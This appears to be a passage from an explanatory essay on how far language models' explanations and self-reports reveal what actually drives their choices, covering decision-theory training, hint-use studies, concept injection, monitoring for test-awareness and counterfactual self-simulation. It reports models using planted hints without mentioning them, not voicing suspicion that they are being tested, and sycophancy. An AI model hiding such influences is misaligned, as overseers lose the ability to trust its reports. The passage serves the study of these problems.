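In a thousand samples, the training also made the model 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from the EDT answer to the CDT answer and 2 switched the other way. Rewarding choices in particular games changed the model's answers to abstract questions, so the choices and the answers probably share some internal causes.

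Still, the answers don't necessarily reveal a belief about what reward cooperating would have brought. The model may just associate CDT with defecting, as one commenter suggested. Its new opinion also depended on the wording of the question. After training, it agreed in 18 of 20 samples that cooperating with a copy is irrational, compared with none before. But it never agreed when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an online forum where many people favour cooperating with copies, recommends irrational behaviour in this game.

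A model's explanations can also leave out what influenced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which researchers planted hints to the answer in a question. The models used the hints but usually didn't mention them in their written reasoning. People's explanations are unreliable in a similar way. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson found that participants confidently gave reasons for choices that demonstrably had other causes.

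Researchers can partly check a model's answers against its internal activity. In *concept injection*, they insert the internal pattern for a concept into a model and see whether it reports the change. Models sometimes do, which shows that their reports can depend on what is happening inside them. Anthropic also monitors internal activity for signs that a model suspects it is being tested, and finds that models don't always mention this suspicion. Mythos 5 repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against such evidence. These methods detect concepts and suspicions that are active while the model is working. It is harder to find what the model expects from an action it isn't considering.

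Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to describe themselves more accurately, using records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to act. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of question. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model may have no internal representation of how often it does something across many situations, because that rate is only a consequence of its policy. If so, a model asked about its general tendencies has no stored rate to report, just as a policy-gradient learner has no stored values to read.

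A more reliable method is to let the model run a copy of itself. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were very poor at estimating what they would have decided without some piece of biasing information, so it let them put the question to a copy that hadn't seen the information. The copy's answer shows directly what the model would have chosen. But if the copy avoids the same action as the original, its choice doesn't show what either expected that action to lead to.
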